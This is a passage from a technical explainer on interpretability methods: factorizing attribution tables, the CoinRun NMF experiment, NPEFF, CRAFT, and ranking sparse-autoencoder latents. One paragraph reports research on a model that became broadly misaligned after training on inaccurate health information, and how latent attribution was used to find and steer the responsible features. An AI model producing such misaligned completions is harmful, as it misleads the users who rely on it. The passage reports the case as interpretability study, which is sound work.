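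Ranking units by their average loss attribution therefore requires absolute values or squares. PCA can use the signed table because it already squares deviations when it computes variances. The result still depends on whether the target tokens come from the data or from the model. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) compares average squared gradients for true labels with those for labels drawn from the model, and notes that the gap between them depends on how well the model matches the data. With true labels, surprising tokens can dominate a table of squares because their gradients are large.

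### Signs, positions and tokens

Attributions for class scores and value estimates can be positive or negative, even when every activation is positive, because a unit can lower the output. PCA and semi-NMF accept negative entries. For methods that require nonnegative entries, a researcher can take absolute values, which removes the distinction between units that raise the output and units that lower it, or split each attribution into a positive and a negative part. Melander and colleagues kept only the positive part when they looked for recurring patterns, so their patterns describe what raises the output but not what lowers it.

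Convolutional layers have an attribution for each channel at each position. Summing over positions gives one number per channel and preserves completeness, since the channel totals still add up to F(a) − F(a′). But if a channel contributes 5 at one position and −5 at another, summing gives 0, whereas separating positive and negative values before summing gives 5 and −5. In the early layers of ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues found that channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, a correlation that weakened with depth. Summing before separating the signs therefore probably cancels more of the attribution in early layers.

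The same choice arises in transformers, where a prediction depends on activations at its own token position and at earlier ones. A researcher can keep a separate row for each position or sum over positions. Melander and colleagues summed over image patches, which are the tokens in a vision transformer, but cautioned that this sum may not suit how these networks organize their computation.

Completeness also requires a layer that all the information passes through. Attributions to the units inside one transformer block can't account for the whole output, because the residual stream carries information around the block. When Melander and colleagues removed all of the attention or the whole MLP from one block of a vision transformer, performance fell by only about 10 percent.

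### When attributions only rescale the columns

In the penultimate layer of many classifiers, a class score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, F(a) = Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ + b. If the target is the same class throughout, the gradient is w on every input. With a baseline of zero, both methods give unit j an attribution of wⱼaⱼ. The whole attribution table is then

B = A × diag(w)

where diag(w) multiplies column j of the activation table A by wⱼ. Fel and colleagues proved that both methods are also optimal in this layer for ranking the components of a factorization by three standard tests, so the more expensive method has no advantage there.

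If A = SC is an exact factorization, then B = S × (C diag(w)). The strengths are the same, and only the entries of the components change scale. For an approximate factorization, the squared error of the attributions is

Σⱼ wⱼ² Σᵢ (Aᵢⱼ − (SC)ᵢⱼ)²

Here i runs over the inputs. Factorizing the attributions therefore amounts to factorizing the activations with more weight on errors in influential units. This can change the result greatly, as in the two-unit example, where the weights were 0 and 4. But the weighting adds only one number per unit, which a researcher can read from the last layer. Dividing each column of attributions by its standard deviation would undo the weighting, apart from flipped signs and columns of zeros.

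New information enters when the gradient differs between inputs. The cat and car table from earlier can illustrate this, if the target is max(unit 1 − unit 3, 0), a crude score for "mainly a cat". Gradient times activation gives:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat close up | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat in front of a large car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

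Unit 1 has an activation of 2 for both the distant cat and the cat in front of the car, but its attribution is 2 in one case and 0 in the other. Multiplying each column by a constant could not produce this difference. The gradient can also vary in the penultimate layer if the target is each image's top class, because every class has its own weights. The attribution table then consists of one block of rows for each predicted class, and each block has its own column scaling.

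### Dependence on the axes

Attributions do not depend on a unit's scale. Multiplying a unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same, and the two factors cancel in the attribution. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists a more general version of this property, which also covers shifts, among its axioms. Attributions therefore avoid the sensitivity to arbitrary scale that affects PCA on activations.

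Rotating the axes is different. If an orthogonal matrix Q rotates the activations to Qa, the gradient g becomes Qg. The sum of the attributions is the dot product of the two vectors, and rotation preserves it:

(Qa) · (Qg) = a · g

Chormai and colleagues proved that rotation also leaves the total unchanged for integrated gradients, where the average gradient along the path replaces g. But each individual attribution is the product of matching entries of a and g, so the attributions computed from Qa and Qg are not a rotated version of the original ones.

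Input B in the two-unit example has activations (10, 1), gradient (0, 4) and attributions (0, 4). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the activations into (11, −9)/√2 and the gradient into (4, 4)/√2. The attributions are now 22 and −18. They still add up to 4, but most of their size comes from unit 1, which has no effect on the output. Rotating all four inputs gives the attribution rows (20, −20), (22, −18), (0, 0) and (2, 2). PCA assigns 99 percent of their variance to a component that tracks unit 1's activity, which is the same error as with the original activations.

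Attributions are therefore most useful when the axes are meaningful in the network's computation. There is some reason to treat single units as meaningful axes just after a nonlinearity, but much less in the residual stream, because the layers that read it can use any direction equally well. Apollo Research holds that hidden layers generally lack obviously preferred axes, so it requires an attribution method to give sensible results when the axes are rotated. If one axis points along the activation vector, that axis should receive the whole attribution. Apollo Research argues that only the straight path satisfies both this requirement and the usual axioms.

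That condition makes the method consistent for one input, but it does not identify useful axes for a dataset. In reply to a commenter, Apollo Research pointed out that following the condition literally would turn every activation vector into its own feature. The activation vector a and the gradient vector g each rotate consistently, and the choice of axes matters only when a researcher multiplies them entry by entry. A researcher who keeps both vectors can compute the attribution of any unit vector u as (u · a)(u · g) without first deciding which axes matter.

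## Non-negative factorization of attributions

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, proposed choosing which table to factorize according to what a researcher wants to know: activations for what the network detected, gradients for what would change its behaviour, and attributions for what caused its present behaviour. Their demonstration, on the image classifier InceptionV1, factorized activations. They made a table with a row for each position in a photograph and a column for each channel, used NMF to reduce hundreds of channels to a handful of groups, and only then estimated each group's effect on a class score. Each photograph had its own factorization, and its groups were of little use for any other image. *CRAFT* (2022) instead applies NMF to activations from a set of images.

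Olah and colleagues did use attributions in one of their factorizations, which was meant to make the groups in one layer combine naturally into the groups of a later layer. Suppose the later layer has two groups, A and B, and a channel in the earlier layer has an activation of 6 at some position, with attributions of 2 to group A and −1 to group B. The procedure divides the 6 in proportion to the absolute attributions, giving 4 to A and 2 to B, and enters these in separate columns. At another position, the same activation of 6 might go entirely to B. NMF then tends to place the two uses of the channel in different components, even though the activations are identical. Because the procedure takes absolute values, a channel that suppresses group B counts the same as one that supports it. They were not confident that this was the best formulation and expected that a better one might replace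 it.

### The CoinRun experiment

In 2020, another team factorized attributions and compared the result with a factorization of activations. They studied a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level. A program generates the levels, so the network can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Because the only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, the network's value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level.

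The network had five convolutional layers and no residual connections, so the attributions to any one layer could account for the whole value estimate. The researchers chose the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, because they found interpretable features much harder to obtain in other layers. They sampled a few thousand frames of play, computed integrated gradients of the value estimate from a baseline of zero, and gave each position in each frame its own row in the matrix.

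The resulting table B had negative entries, which NMF can't accept. The researchers split it into a positive part B⁺ and a negative part B⁻, both non-negative, so that B = B⁺ − B⁻. They then stacked the two parts as separate rows and ran NMF once on the taller table. Both parts share the same components C, so

B⁺ ≈ S⁺C and B⁻ ≈ S⁻C, and therefore B ≈ (S⁺ − S⁻)C

Each component is a non-negative pattern over the channels, and its strength at a position can be positive ("good news" for the agent, in the researchers' words) or negative ("bad news").

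They noted that they could also have placed the two parts side by side, in separate columns. This gives B ≈ S(C⁺ − C⁻), where the strengths are non-negative and the components have signs. The choice affects which channels can share a component. Suppose two channels have attributions of (2, 1) at one position and (−2, −1) at another. With stacking, a single component, (2, 1), describes both positions, at strengths of 1 and −1. Side by side, the rows become (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1), which require two components. If the channels instead always have opposite effects, with attributions of (2, −1) wherever they are active, one component is enough side by side, but stacking produces the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), which require two.

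The CoinRun method therefore tends to separate channels that push the value in opposite directions at the same position, even if the network always uses them together. Semi-NMF, which Shafran and colleagues applied to language model activations, has the same form as the side-by-side version and would work on the signed table without splitting it.

### Comparing components by eye

The researchers considered NMF more effective on attributions than on activations. In both cases, most components were close to single channels, so the factorization mainly selected the most relevant channels. The results differed when they used only a few components. Four components from the attributions picked out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. When they factorized the activations into 16 components, the first four responded to two kinds of wall, the ends of platforms,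 and the squares in the corner of the screen that show the agent's velocity. The coin component was seventh, and the clearest buzzsaw component was fourteenth.

Walls and platforms appear in nearly every frame, so they account for much of the activation, but they probably affect the agent's chances less than a coin or a buzzsaw does. Attributions were also highly concentrated. In one frame, ten combinations of position and channel made up more than 80 percent of the total absolute attribution.

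The researchers made this comparison by eye and did not score the two sets of components on a common test. They wrote the labels by hand after looking at the image patches that activated each component most, and they cherry-picked the frame that illustrates the attributions. Comparing four components with the first four of sixteen is also unfair, because NMF does not rank components as PCA does. A four-component factorization of the activations might have merged or replaced some of the wall and platform components.

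Weighting by influence also did not guarantee readable components. The researchers trained further networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels and extracted eight components from each by the same method. For two networks at each number of levels, two people scored how consistently each component focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. Average scores ranged from 4 to 53 percent for networks trained on 100 levels, and from 70 to 96 percent for those trained on 100,000. The scorers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and the researchers called the results illustrative. In one network trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly over time and the components focused on irrelevant background objects, which suggests that the network had memorized the levels. A good attribution method should show such cues if the network relies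 on them.

The components helped explain particular errors. In one frame, the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent because the network treated a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent when the crouching agent, against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw component.

### Removing a component from the network

To test the components, the researchers edited the network's weights. For a component v, they multiplied the weights of the following layer by the matrix

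P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This projects out v, so the following layer no longer receives any activity along that direction. They edited one copy of the network to remove the buzzsaw component and another to remove the component for enemies moving left, then ran each on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
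|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw component removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy component removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw component made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common and did not increase other kinds of failure. The components came from the value estimate and the test measured how the agent played, so the network must use at least some of the same information to estimate value and to choose actions. The enemy edit was less specific, since failures from enemies moving right rose eightfold. The researchers point out that enemies can change direction, which may explain some of this increase.

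The last row shows how often the original network fails when it can't see buzzsaws at all. Removing the component produced only 39 percent of the increase in failures that this blindness causes, so the edited network could still detect many buzzsaws. Because the network has no connections that bypass the layer, the remaining information must have travelled through other directions in the same 32 channels. The researchers repeated the procedure to find and remove these directions too, but could not get beyond about 50 percent blindness without harming the agent's other abilities. The component was an important part of how the network detected buzzsaws, but treating it as the whole mechanism would greatly overestimate the effect of removing it.

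The edits do not show that factorizing attributions gave better components than factorizing activations. NMF on activations also found a buzzsaw component, which was probably close to a single channel too, and the researchers did not report removing it.

### Using an attribution pattern as an activation direction

The edit treated each component as a direction in the activations, although NMF had found it in the attributions, where a feature's direction is generally different. Suppose a feature activates two channels in the pattern (1, 3), and the gradient of the value with respect to them is (3, 1). The feature's attributions are then (3, 3), which add up to 6. Projecting (1, 3) out of the activations leaves (0, 0), which removes the contribution. Projecting out the attribution pattern (3, 3) leaves (−1, 1), which contributes −3 + 1 = −2, so the edit would reverse the feature's effect instead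 of removing it.

The problem disappears if the feature occupies a single channel. An activation pattern of (1, 0) and an attribution pattern of (3, 0) differ in length but point the same way, so projecting out either one has the same result. The CoinRun components each came close to occupying a single channel, and the edit amounted to setting one channel's outgoing weights to zero. The procedure could fail in a layer where features spread over many units. In such a layer, a researcher would first have to recover the activation pattern that corresponds to each attribution component.

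Because the components were nearly single channels, it is also unclear how much NMF contributed. Ranking the 32 channels by average absolute attribution might have selected many of the same channels.

### Unexpected signs and unexplained attribution

The sign of a component's strength did not always match the object. Coins usually had positive attributions and enemies negative ones, but in one frame the buzzsaw component was positive at one position and negative at the next. The researchers' best guess was that when objects are correlated, a network can compute the same value in several ways. Suppose a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of the level, and the value should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. One network could add 1 point for each, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Their value estimates would be nearly identical,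 but the wall's attribution would be positive in the first network and negative in the second. If this explanation is right, the negative attribution correctly describes the second network's arithmetic, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network predicts failure whenever a wall is in view.

Unusual frames caused a different problem. When the network mistook the agent for a buzzsaw, most components had large positive and large negative attributions at once. The researchers had no good explanation, but suggested that the features might be interacting in more complicated ways than usual. The components also missed a substantial part of the attribution in such frames. Integrated gradients account for the full difference between the value and its baseline, but a few components fitted to thousands of frames reproduce only part of it, and a single odd frame has little influence on the fit.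 The researchers displayed the missing part as an extra "residual" feature, which is useful because the components may be worst at describing the frames that most need explaining.

### Factorizing parameter gradients instead

*Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2026; first version 2023) describes a related method, NPEFF, which avoids negative entries by squaring gradients. NPEFF examines a network's parameters (the weights set by training) instead of its hidden units. It is based on the premise that when a model processes examples in the same way, its outputs on them should be sensitive to the same parameters.

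For each example x, let g(y) be the gradient of log p(y), the log-probability of output y, with respect to all the parameters. NPEFF uses the matrix

M(x) = Σᵧ p(y) g(y) g(y)ᵀ

This is the Fisher information matrix for a single example. If the parameters change by a small amount δ, the model's output distribution shifts by about ½ δᵀM(x)δ, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Each diagonal entry of M(x) is the average squared gradient for one parameter. Squares can't cancel, so the diagonal shows influence that would cancel out in a signed average. It also covers every possible output, so there is no need to choose a target. In the simplest variant, from 2023, each example's diagonal is one row of a table with a column for every parameter. All the entries are non-negative, so ordinary NMF can be applied directly.

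The diagonal leaves out how parameters work together. Gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give squares of (1, 1), although in the first case raising both parameters changes the output and in the second case the two changes cancel. The full matrices differ, because their off-diagonal entries are 1 and −1. The 2026 version keeps this information by approximating each matrix as

M(x) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

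Each component is now a direction h in parameter space, whose entries can have either sign, and w measures how strongly each example depends on that direction. The algorithm alternates between an update for w that resembles NMF's multiplicative rule and a gradient step for h. Matena and Raffel also scale every example's matrix to the same size so that the few examples with the largest gradients, which are usually atypical, don't dominate the fit.

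For a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, these matrices are far too large to store, so Matena and Raffel replaced each gradient with roughly 8,000 to 16,000 random combinations of its entries. These combinations approximately preserve the dot products between gradients.

### How NPEFF compares with factorizing activations

Matena and Raffel applied NPEFF to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting questions into 10 topics, recognizing 151 kinds of request, and answering trivia questions. One component responded most to questions about losing weight quickly, and another to questions about the year in which someone died. Human judges found a common theme in 78 percent of the topic components and 90 percent of the trivia components they saw, compared with at most 3 percent of random groups of examples.

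For comparison, they also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which is closely related to PCA, to both gradients and activations. The table shows the percentage of components whose 16 strongest examples all received the same prediction:

| Method | Sentiment | Topics | Requests | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 69.1 | 35.7 | 22.9 | 27.4 |
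| NPEFF, gradient of predicted output only | 69.5 | 94.7 | 87.1 | 85.7 |
| SVD of gradients | 19.9 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| SVD of activations | 11.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder on activations | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Activation-based components were less closely tied to predictions, which Matena and Raffel attribute to activations containing a lot of information that is irrelevant to the output. But the gap between the two SVD rows, which differ only in the data, is much smaller than the gap between NPEFF and the autoencoder. With the same predicted-output gradients, switching from SVD to the non-negative method raised the share from 1.1 to 94.7 percent on the topic task. Much of NPEFF's advantage on this measure therefore seems to come from how it factorizes the data, not just from its use of gradients.

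A higher percentage isn't always better either. If several influences combine to produce a prediction, some components should be strong on examples where a different influence determined the outcome. Matena and Raffel therefore also counted components whose top examples shared a correct label but not a prediction. NPEFF found more of these than the autoencoder on all three tasks with fixed labels: 15.0 percent against 1.0 for sentiment, 1.9 against 1.0 for topics, and 20.5 against 6.3 for requests. The version that used only the predicted output's gradient fell to 0.3 percent for topics and 1.8 for requests, because it missed influences that favoured other answers.

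Such components can reveal abilities that don't show in the model's answers. Without examples in its prompt, SmolLM2 classified 63.8 percent of the reviews correctly. Matena and Raffel labelled components by the correct sentiment of their top examples, then classified the reviews by adding up the strengths for each label. This method was correct for 88.7 percent of the reviews. With six examples in its prompt, the model reached 91.6 percent. A component can thus affect the output probabilities without determining the answer.

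They also changed the parameters along each component's direction. The output shifted 12 to 45 times as much on the component's top 16 examples as on random examples, depending on the task, compared with 2 to 6 times for SVD directions. The top examples were no more sensitive than random examples to parameter changes in general, so the effects were specific to the components. The autoencoder had no equivalent parameter change, so the activation-based method was not tested causally.

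### What parameter gradients leave out

Activations enter NPEFF only through the gradients. The weight wᵢⱼ carries the activation aⱼ of unit j to unit i of the next layer. On a single pass through the layer, the gradient for that weight is aⱼ times the gradient at unit i's input, so an inactive unit gives all its outgoing weights a gradient of zero. If unit j's outgoing weights carry all of its influence, the sum of each weight times its gradient equals the unit's activation times its gradient. NPEFF omits the multiplication by the weights and squares the gradients, so it measures how sensitive the prediction is to a parameter rather than how much a unit contributed to it.

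Working with parameters removes the need to choose a layer or a baseline. The full matrix version also gives the same result if the parameter axes are rotated, but the diagonal version does not.

However, the components are harder to connect to a particular input. A transformer uses the same parameters at every token, and the gradient adds up their effects, so a component doesn't show which words mattered. It also doesn't give a direction for detecting a feature in the activations. And because h and −h give the same hhᵀ, a component doesn't show which way to change the parameters to favour an answer, so Matena and Raffel tried both directions and reported the larger effect.

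Later work on parameter gradients has also used sparse methods. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs each example's gradient from a few learned directions in parameter space. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) trained a sparse dictionary on loss gradients from 5,000 documents used to fine-tune the language model Gemma 3 4B. Rosser first rescaled the gradients to keep the directions that most affected the loss from dominating. The clearest of the 500 dictionary entries corresponded to tasks such as arithmetic and correcting grammar, but for 457 of the 500, the gradients of the top documents had little in common, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

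Rosser then changed the model's parameters along five selected entries. One raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent, and another reduced requests for missing information from 50 percent to zero. The bulleted-list entry had a similarity score of only 0.10, while an entry for yes-or-no answers scored 0.65 but raised the share of such answers by only 12 percentage points. The apparent consistency of an entry's documents was therefore a poor guide to how much the entry could change the model's behaviour.

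## Factorizing activations first and ranking the parts afterwards

Researchers looking for influential features more often factorize the activations as usual, then estimate how much each component affects the output and ignore those with little effect. The components are still directions in the activations, so researchers can ablate them or steer with them without first converting an attribution pattern back into an activation pattern.

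### CRAFT

*CRAFT* explains one class of an image classifier at a time. It starts with the images that the network assigns to the class, including any it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It takes crops from these images, resizes them and passes them through the network. Averaging each channel over positions gives one row of activations per crop, and NMF factorizes the resulting table. For the class "chain saw", the components seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. If a component is hard to interpret, a researcher can split it into narrower ones by taking the 10 percent of crops in which it is strongest and factorizing their activations in an earlier layer.

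Jeans and vegetation may simply appear in many photographs of chain saws. To find out which components the network uses, CRAFT weakens them at random. It multiplies the strength of each component i by a random number mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered strengths, and runs the rest of the network to get a class score Y. After many such draws, it computes each component's total Sobol index, a measure from the field of sensitivity analysis:

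Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only mᵢ can change. For example, suppose one component adds 3 to the score at full strength and another subtracts 4, so that Y = 3m₁ − 4m₂ plus a constant. The indices are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. The component that lowers the score ranks first because variance doesn't depend on the sign of the effect. If the components instead interact, with Y = m₁m₂, each index is 4/7. The indices sum to more than 1 because each includes the whole effect of the interaction.

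### Deletion tests and human tests

The researchers checked the ranking on more than 100,000 images by removing components in order of importance and recording how fast the class score fell. The score fell faster when Sobol indices set the order than when TCAV did, an older measure based on the gradient along each component. This also held when they replaced NMF with PCA or two other factorizations. Both rankings used the same components, so the test shows that Sobol indices order components better, but it doesn't show whether NMF found the right ones.

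In another experiment, participants studied a classifier's decisions together with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images without help. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, participants who had seen CRAFT's explanations were right 91 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the session, compared with 56 to 66 percent for those who had seen none. The best older heatmap method reached 78 to 86 percent. On a task with leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best heatmaps. On two similar species of fox, participants did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation, and no other method helped either.

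This experiment tested components, rankings and heatmaps together, so the ranking's contribution is unclear. In a separate test, people had to identify which of five crops came from a different component. Machine learning experts were right 70 percent of the time and other participants 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The components therefore looked fairly coherent to people, but this test did not measure whether the network relied on them.

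### Extraction and importance as separate problems

Fel and colleagues turned this two-step procedure into a general framework. A network may represent the grass in a photograph of a St Bernard even if the grass has no effect on the classification, and a good factorization should still find it. The framework therefore separates finding components, which is a factorization problem, from scoring them, which is an attribution problem. Any attribution method can score the components, using their strengths in place of hidden units.

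The framework has a simple solution in the penultimate layer, where the class score is F(a) = w · a + b. If an image's activations are approximately Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ, with strengths uᵢ and components vᵢ, the score is

F ≈ Σᵢ uᵢ(vᵢ · w) + b

Each component contributes cᵢ = uᵢ(vᵢ · w) to the score, regardless of the other components. Gradient times strength and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero both equal cᵢ, and ablating the component lowers the score by cᵢ. RISE, which averages the score over random masks that keep the component, gives different numbers in the same order. Removing the largest contributions first lowers the score as quickly as possible, so all four methods are optimal for deletion tests in this layer.

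Other measures give different results even here. The gradient alone is vᵢ · w, which does not depend on how strong the component is in the image. A Sobol index is proportional to cᵢ², so it loses the sign. In earlier layers of ResNet-50, where the output is not a weighted sum, importance estimates were generally less faithful on these tests.

Scoring components separately for each image can also explain particular mistakes. Peel texture was the most important component in 90 percent of the images that Fel and colleagues examined for the class "lemon", and it led the network to classify an orange as a lemon. When the most important component was instead one for piles of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40 percent of the time.

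### Ranking the latents of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents, so researchers need a way to choose among them. Many pick the latents whose activations best track a behaviour, but those latents may not affect it. Suppose two units always have the same value and the output equals the second unit. Both correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the first has no effect on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use this example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* and prove that activations and outputs recorded on ordinary inputs do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. The gradient, which is 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second, supplies the missing information.

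They tested this on four language models by ablating single latents. Among ablations that had an effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A linear regression of the output on the latent's activation was right in only 17 to 35 percent. The regression did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token, where many latents were inactive, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Gradients also gave good predictions of the effects of steering up to roughly a latent's maximum observed activation, but were very inaccurate for most latents at five times that level.

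Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, ranked latents in Gemma 2 9B by gradient times activation. On questions the model had answered correctly, setting the ten highest-ranked latents to zero cut accuracy to 51 percent, compared with 92 percent for the ten latents with the highest average activation. The ranking worked much less well for steering. When they replaced these latents with the top ten from another question about the same passage, the model gave the other question's answer only 8 percent of the time, against 5 percent for the activation ranking. The latents a model needs to give an answer may therefore not be enough to produce that answer when it is asked a different question.

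Attribution can also single out latents behind an unwanted behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected pairs of misaligned and acceptable responses to the same prompts. For a latent with direction d, they computed

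−(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

at each token of the prompt, where g is the gradient of the loss on the response, a is the activation vector and ā is its average over many prompts. A positive value means that the latent made the response more likely. They then subtracted the acceptable response's value from the misaligned one's. Because both responses follow the same prompt, the activations there are identical, and only the gradients distinguish the two cases.

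Many of the 100 latents with the largest differences could steer a model towards or away from misalignment. Fewer could do so among the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. But this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of gradients, because the first ranking compared two responses from a single model and the second compared two models.

Researchers can also measure a latent's effect directly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* describes an output score, computed by amplifying a latent on a neutral prompt and checking whether the tokens it should promote become more likely. On the steering benchmark AxBench, discarding latents with scores below 0.1 raised the average result from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The AxBench paper had reported only 0.19 and 0.14 for autoencoders in these layers, so using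 those figures as the baseline would exaggerate the filter's effect. The filtered averages also cover only the latents that passed, and filtering provides no replacement for the others. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports further gains from selecting latents by how they change the model's confidence in its tokens. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the latents with the best activation statistics is suboptimal for steering.

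The ranking method can matter as much as the components. When Arora and colleagues ranked single units by integrated gradients, they needed somewhat more units than latents to account for verb agreement. They closed this gap without any factorization by switching to RelP, which multiplies each activation by its gradient in a version of the model where linear approximations replace the nonlinear steps.

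### Semi-NMF without a ranking

Components can affect the output even if they weren't selected for that effect. Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the hidden units inside the MLP blocks of language models. Each block's output weights convert its components into directions in the residual stream. To test 100 components per layer, they amplified each one at several strengths while the model continued the phrase "I think that". Another language model rated the text's fluency and how well it expressed the component's concept.

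Semi-NMF components scored higher than autoencoder latents in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. But Shafran and colleagues sampled the public autoencoders' latents at random, and latents with high output scores would probably have done better. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons at large scale are still limited.

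The components for the seven days of the week also shared a core set of units. Amplifying this set raised the scores of all seven day names, while amplifying the units specific to one day raised that day's score and lowered most of the others. Factorizing activations can therefore find structure that matters to the output, at least for a concept the researchers had chosen in advance and covered with many example sentences.

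### Features that ranking cannot recover

If a factorization has already separated an influential feature, ranking can find it however little variance it explains. In the earlier two-unit example, it would put the influential unit's component first. Ranking fails when the feature has no component of its own. Suppose unit 1 responds to grass, unit 2 to water and unit 3 weakly to ducks, and the score for "duck" is 10 times unit 3:

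| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Duck score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on grass | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Grass | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duck on water | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Water | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With three components, NMF assigns a separate component to each unit, and any sensible ranking selects the one for the third unit. With two components, the best fit is close to (10, 0, 0.5) and (0, 10, 0.5). The squared error is then only 0.25 percent of the table's total sum of squares, but the reconstructed activations give every image a duck score of about 5.

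Ranking assigns each component a contribution of about 5 wherever it is present. The duck feature is therefore missed, and a reader would wrongly conclude that grass and water raise the duck score. Ablation in the real network doesn't expose the mistake, because subtracting the grass component from the empty grass image also removes 0.5 from unit 3 and lowers the score by 5. Comparing the original and rebuilt scores would reveal a problem, but fixing it requires a new factorization. Factorizing the attribution table would recover the duck feature with a single component, because only unit 3 has non-zero entries there.

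Using more components helps in this example, but a real network may have many larger patterns that take up the extra components first. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on artificial data in which some features were active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder explained 71 percent of the variance but mostly recovered the most frequent features. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), features that overlap with many others can also shrink or vanish in the dictionary.

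Adding components doesn't help at all if two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. In the example with two identical units, a factorization would combine them into one component, (1, 1), and ranking could only score the pair as a whole.

A ranking can favour the least reproducible components. In some language models, a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that separately trained autoencoders reconstruct this direction from different latents, which then dominate the importance rankings. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Delisle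 and Tan largely solved this by removing the direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

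## Principal components chosen for relevance

Ranking is limited to directions that a factorization has already found, but the network's response can also guide the search for directions. Researchers have run PCA on tables of attributions since around 1990, but the result depends on the axes they use for the activations, as the rotated two-unit example showed. Chormai and colleagues' principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) avoids this problem by keeping the activations and the network's response as two separate vectors and looking for directions along which both are large. A companion method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), splits a prediction into several parts.

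### The relevance of a direction

For each input, PRCA uses the activation vector a and a context vector c, which describes how the target responds to each activation. In the simplest case, c is the gradient. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, c is the average gradient along the path. In most of their tests, Chormai and colleagues computed c with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the class score and passes it back one layer at a time, splitting each unit's share among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to activation times weight. A unit's entry in c is its final share divided by its activation, or zero if the unit is inactive.

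They also used Shapley values. A unit's Shapley value is its average effect when the units are added one by one in many different orders. To approximate a context vector, which Shapley values don't produce directly, they divided each channel's Shapley value by the channel's total activation.

As in the earlier formula for gradients, the relevance of a direction u with length one is

R(u) = (u · a)(u · c)

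u · a is how much of the input lies along the direction u, and u · c is how strongly the target responds to movement along it. A direction with high variance but no effect on the target has u · c = 0, so its relevance is zero. The relevance of a subspace is the sum of the relevances of any set of perpendicular directions that span it. The relevances of a full set of p perpendicular directions add up to a · c, which is also the sum of the ordinary attributions. Some directions can have negative relevance, and others can have more than this total.

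### Deriving the components

PRCA looks for the direction with the highest average relevance over a dataset, such as photographs of one class. Let E stand for that average, and let ac′ be the p × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢcⱼ. Then

E[(u · a)(u · c)] = u′E[ac′]u = ½ u′E[ac′ + ca′]u

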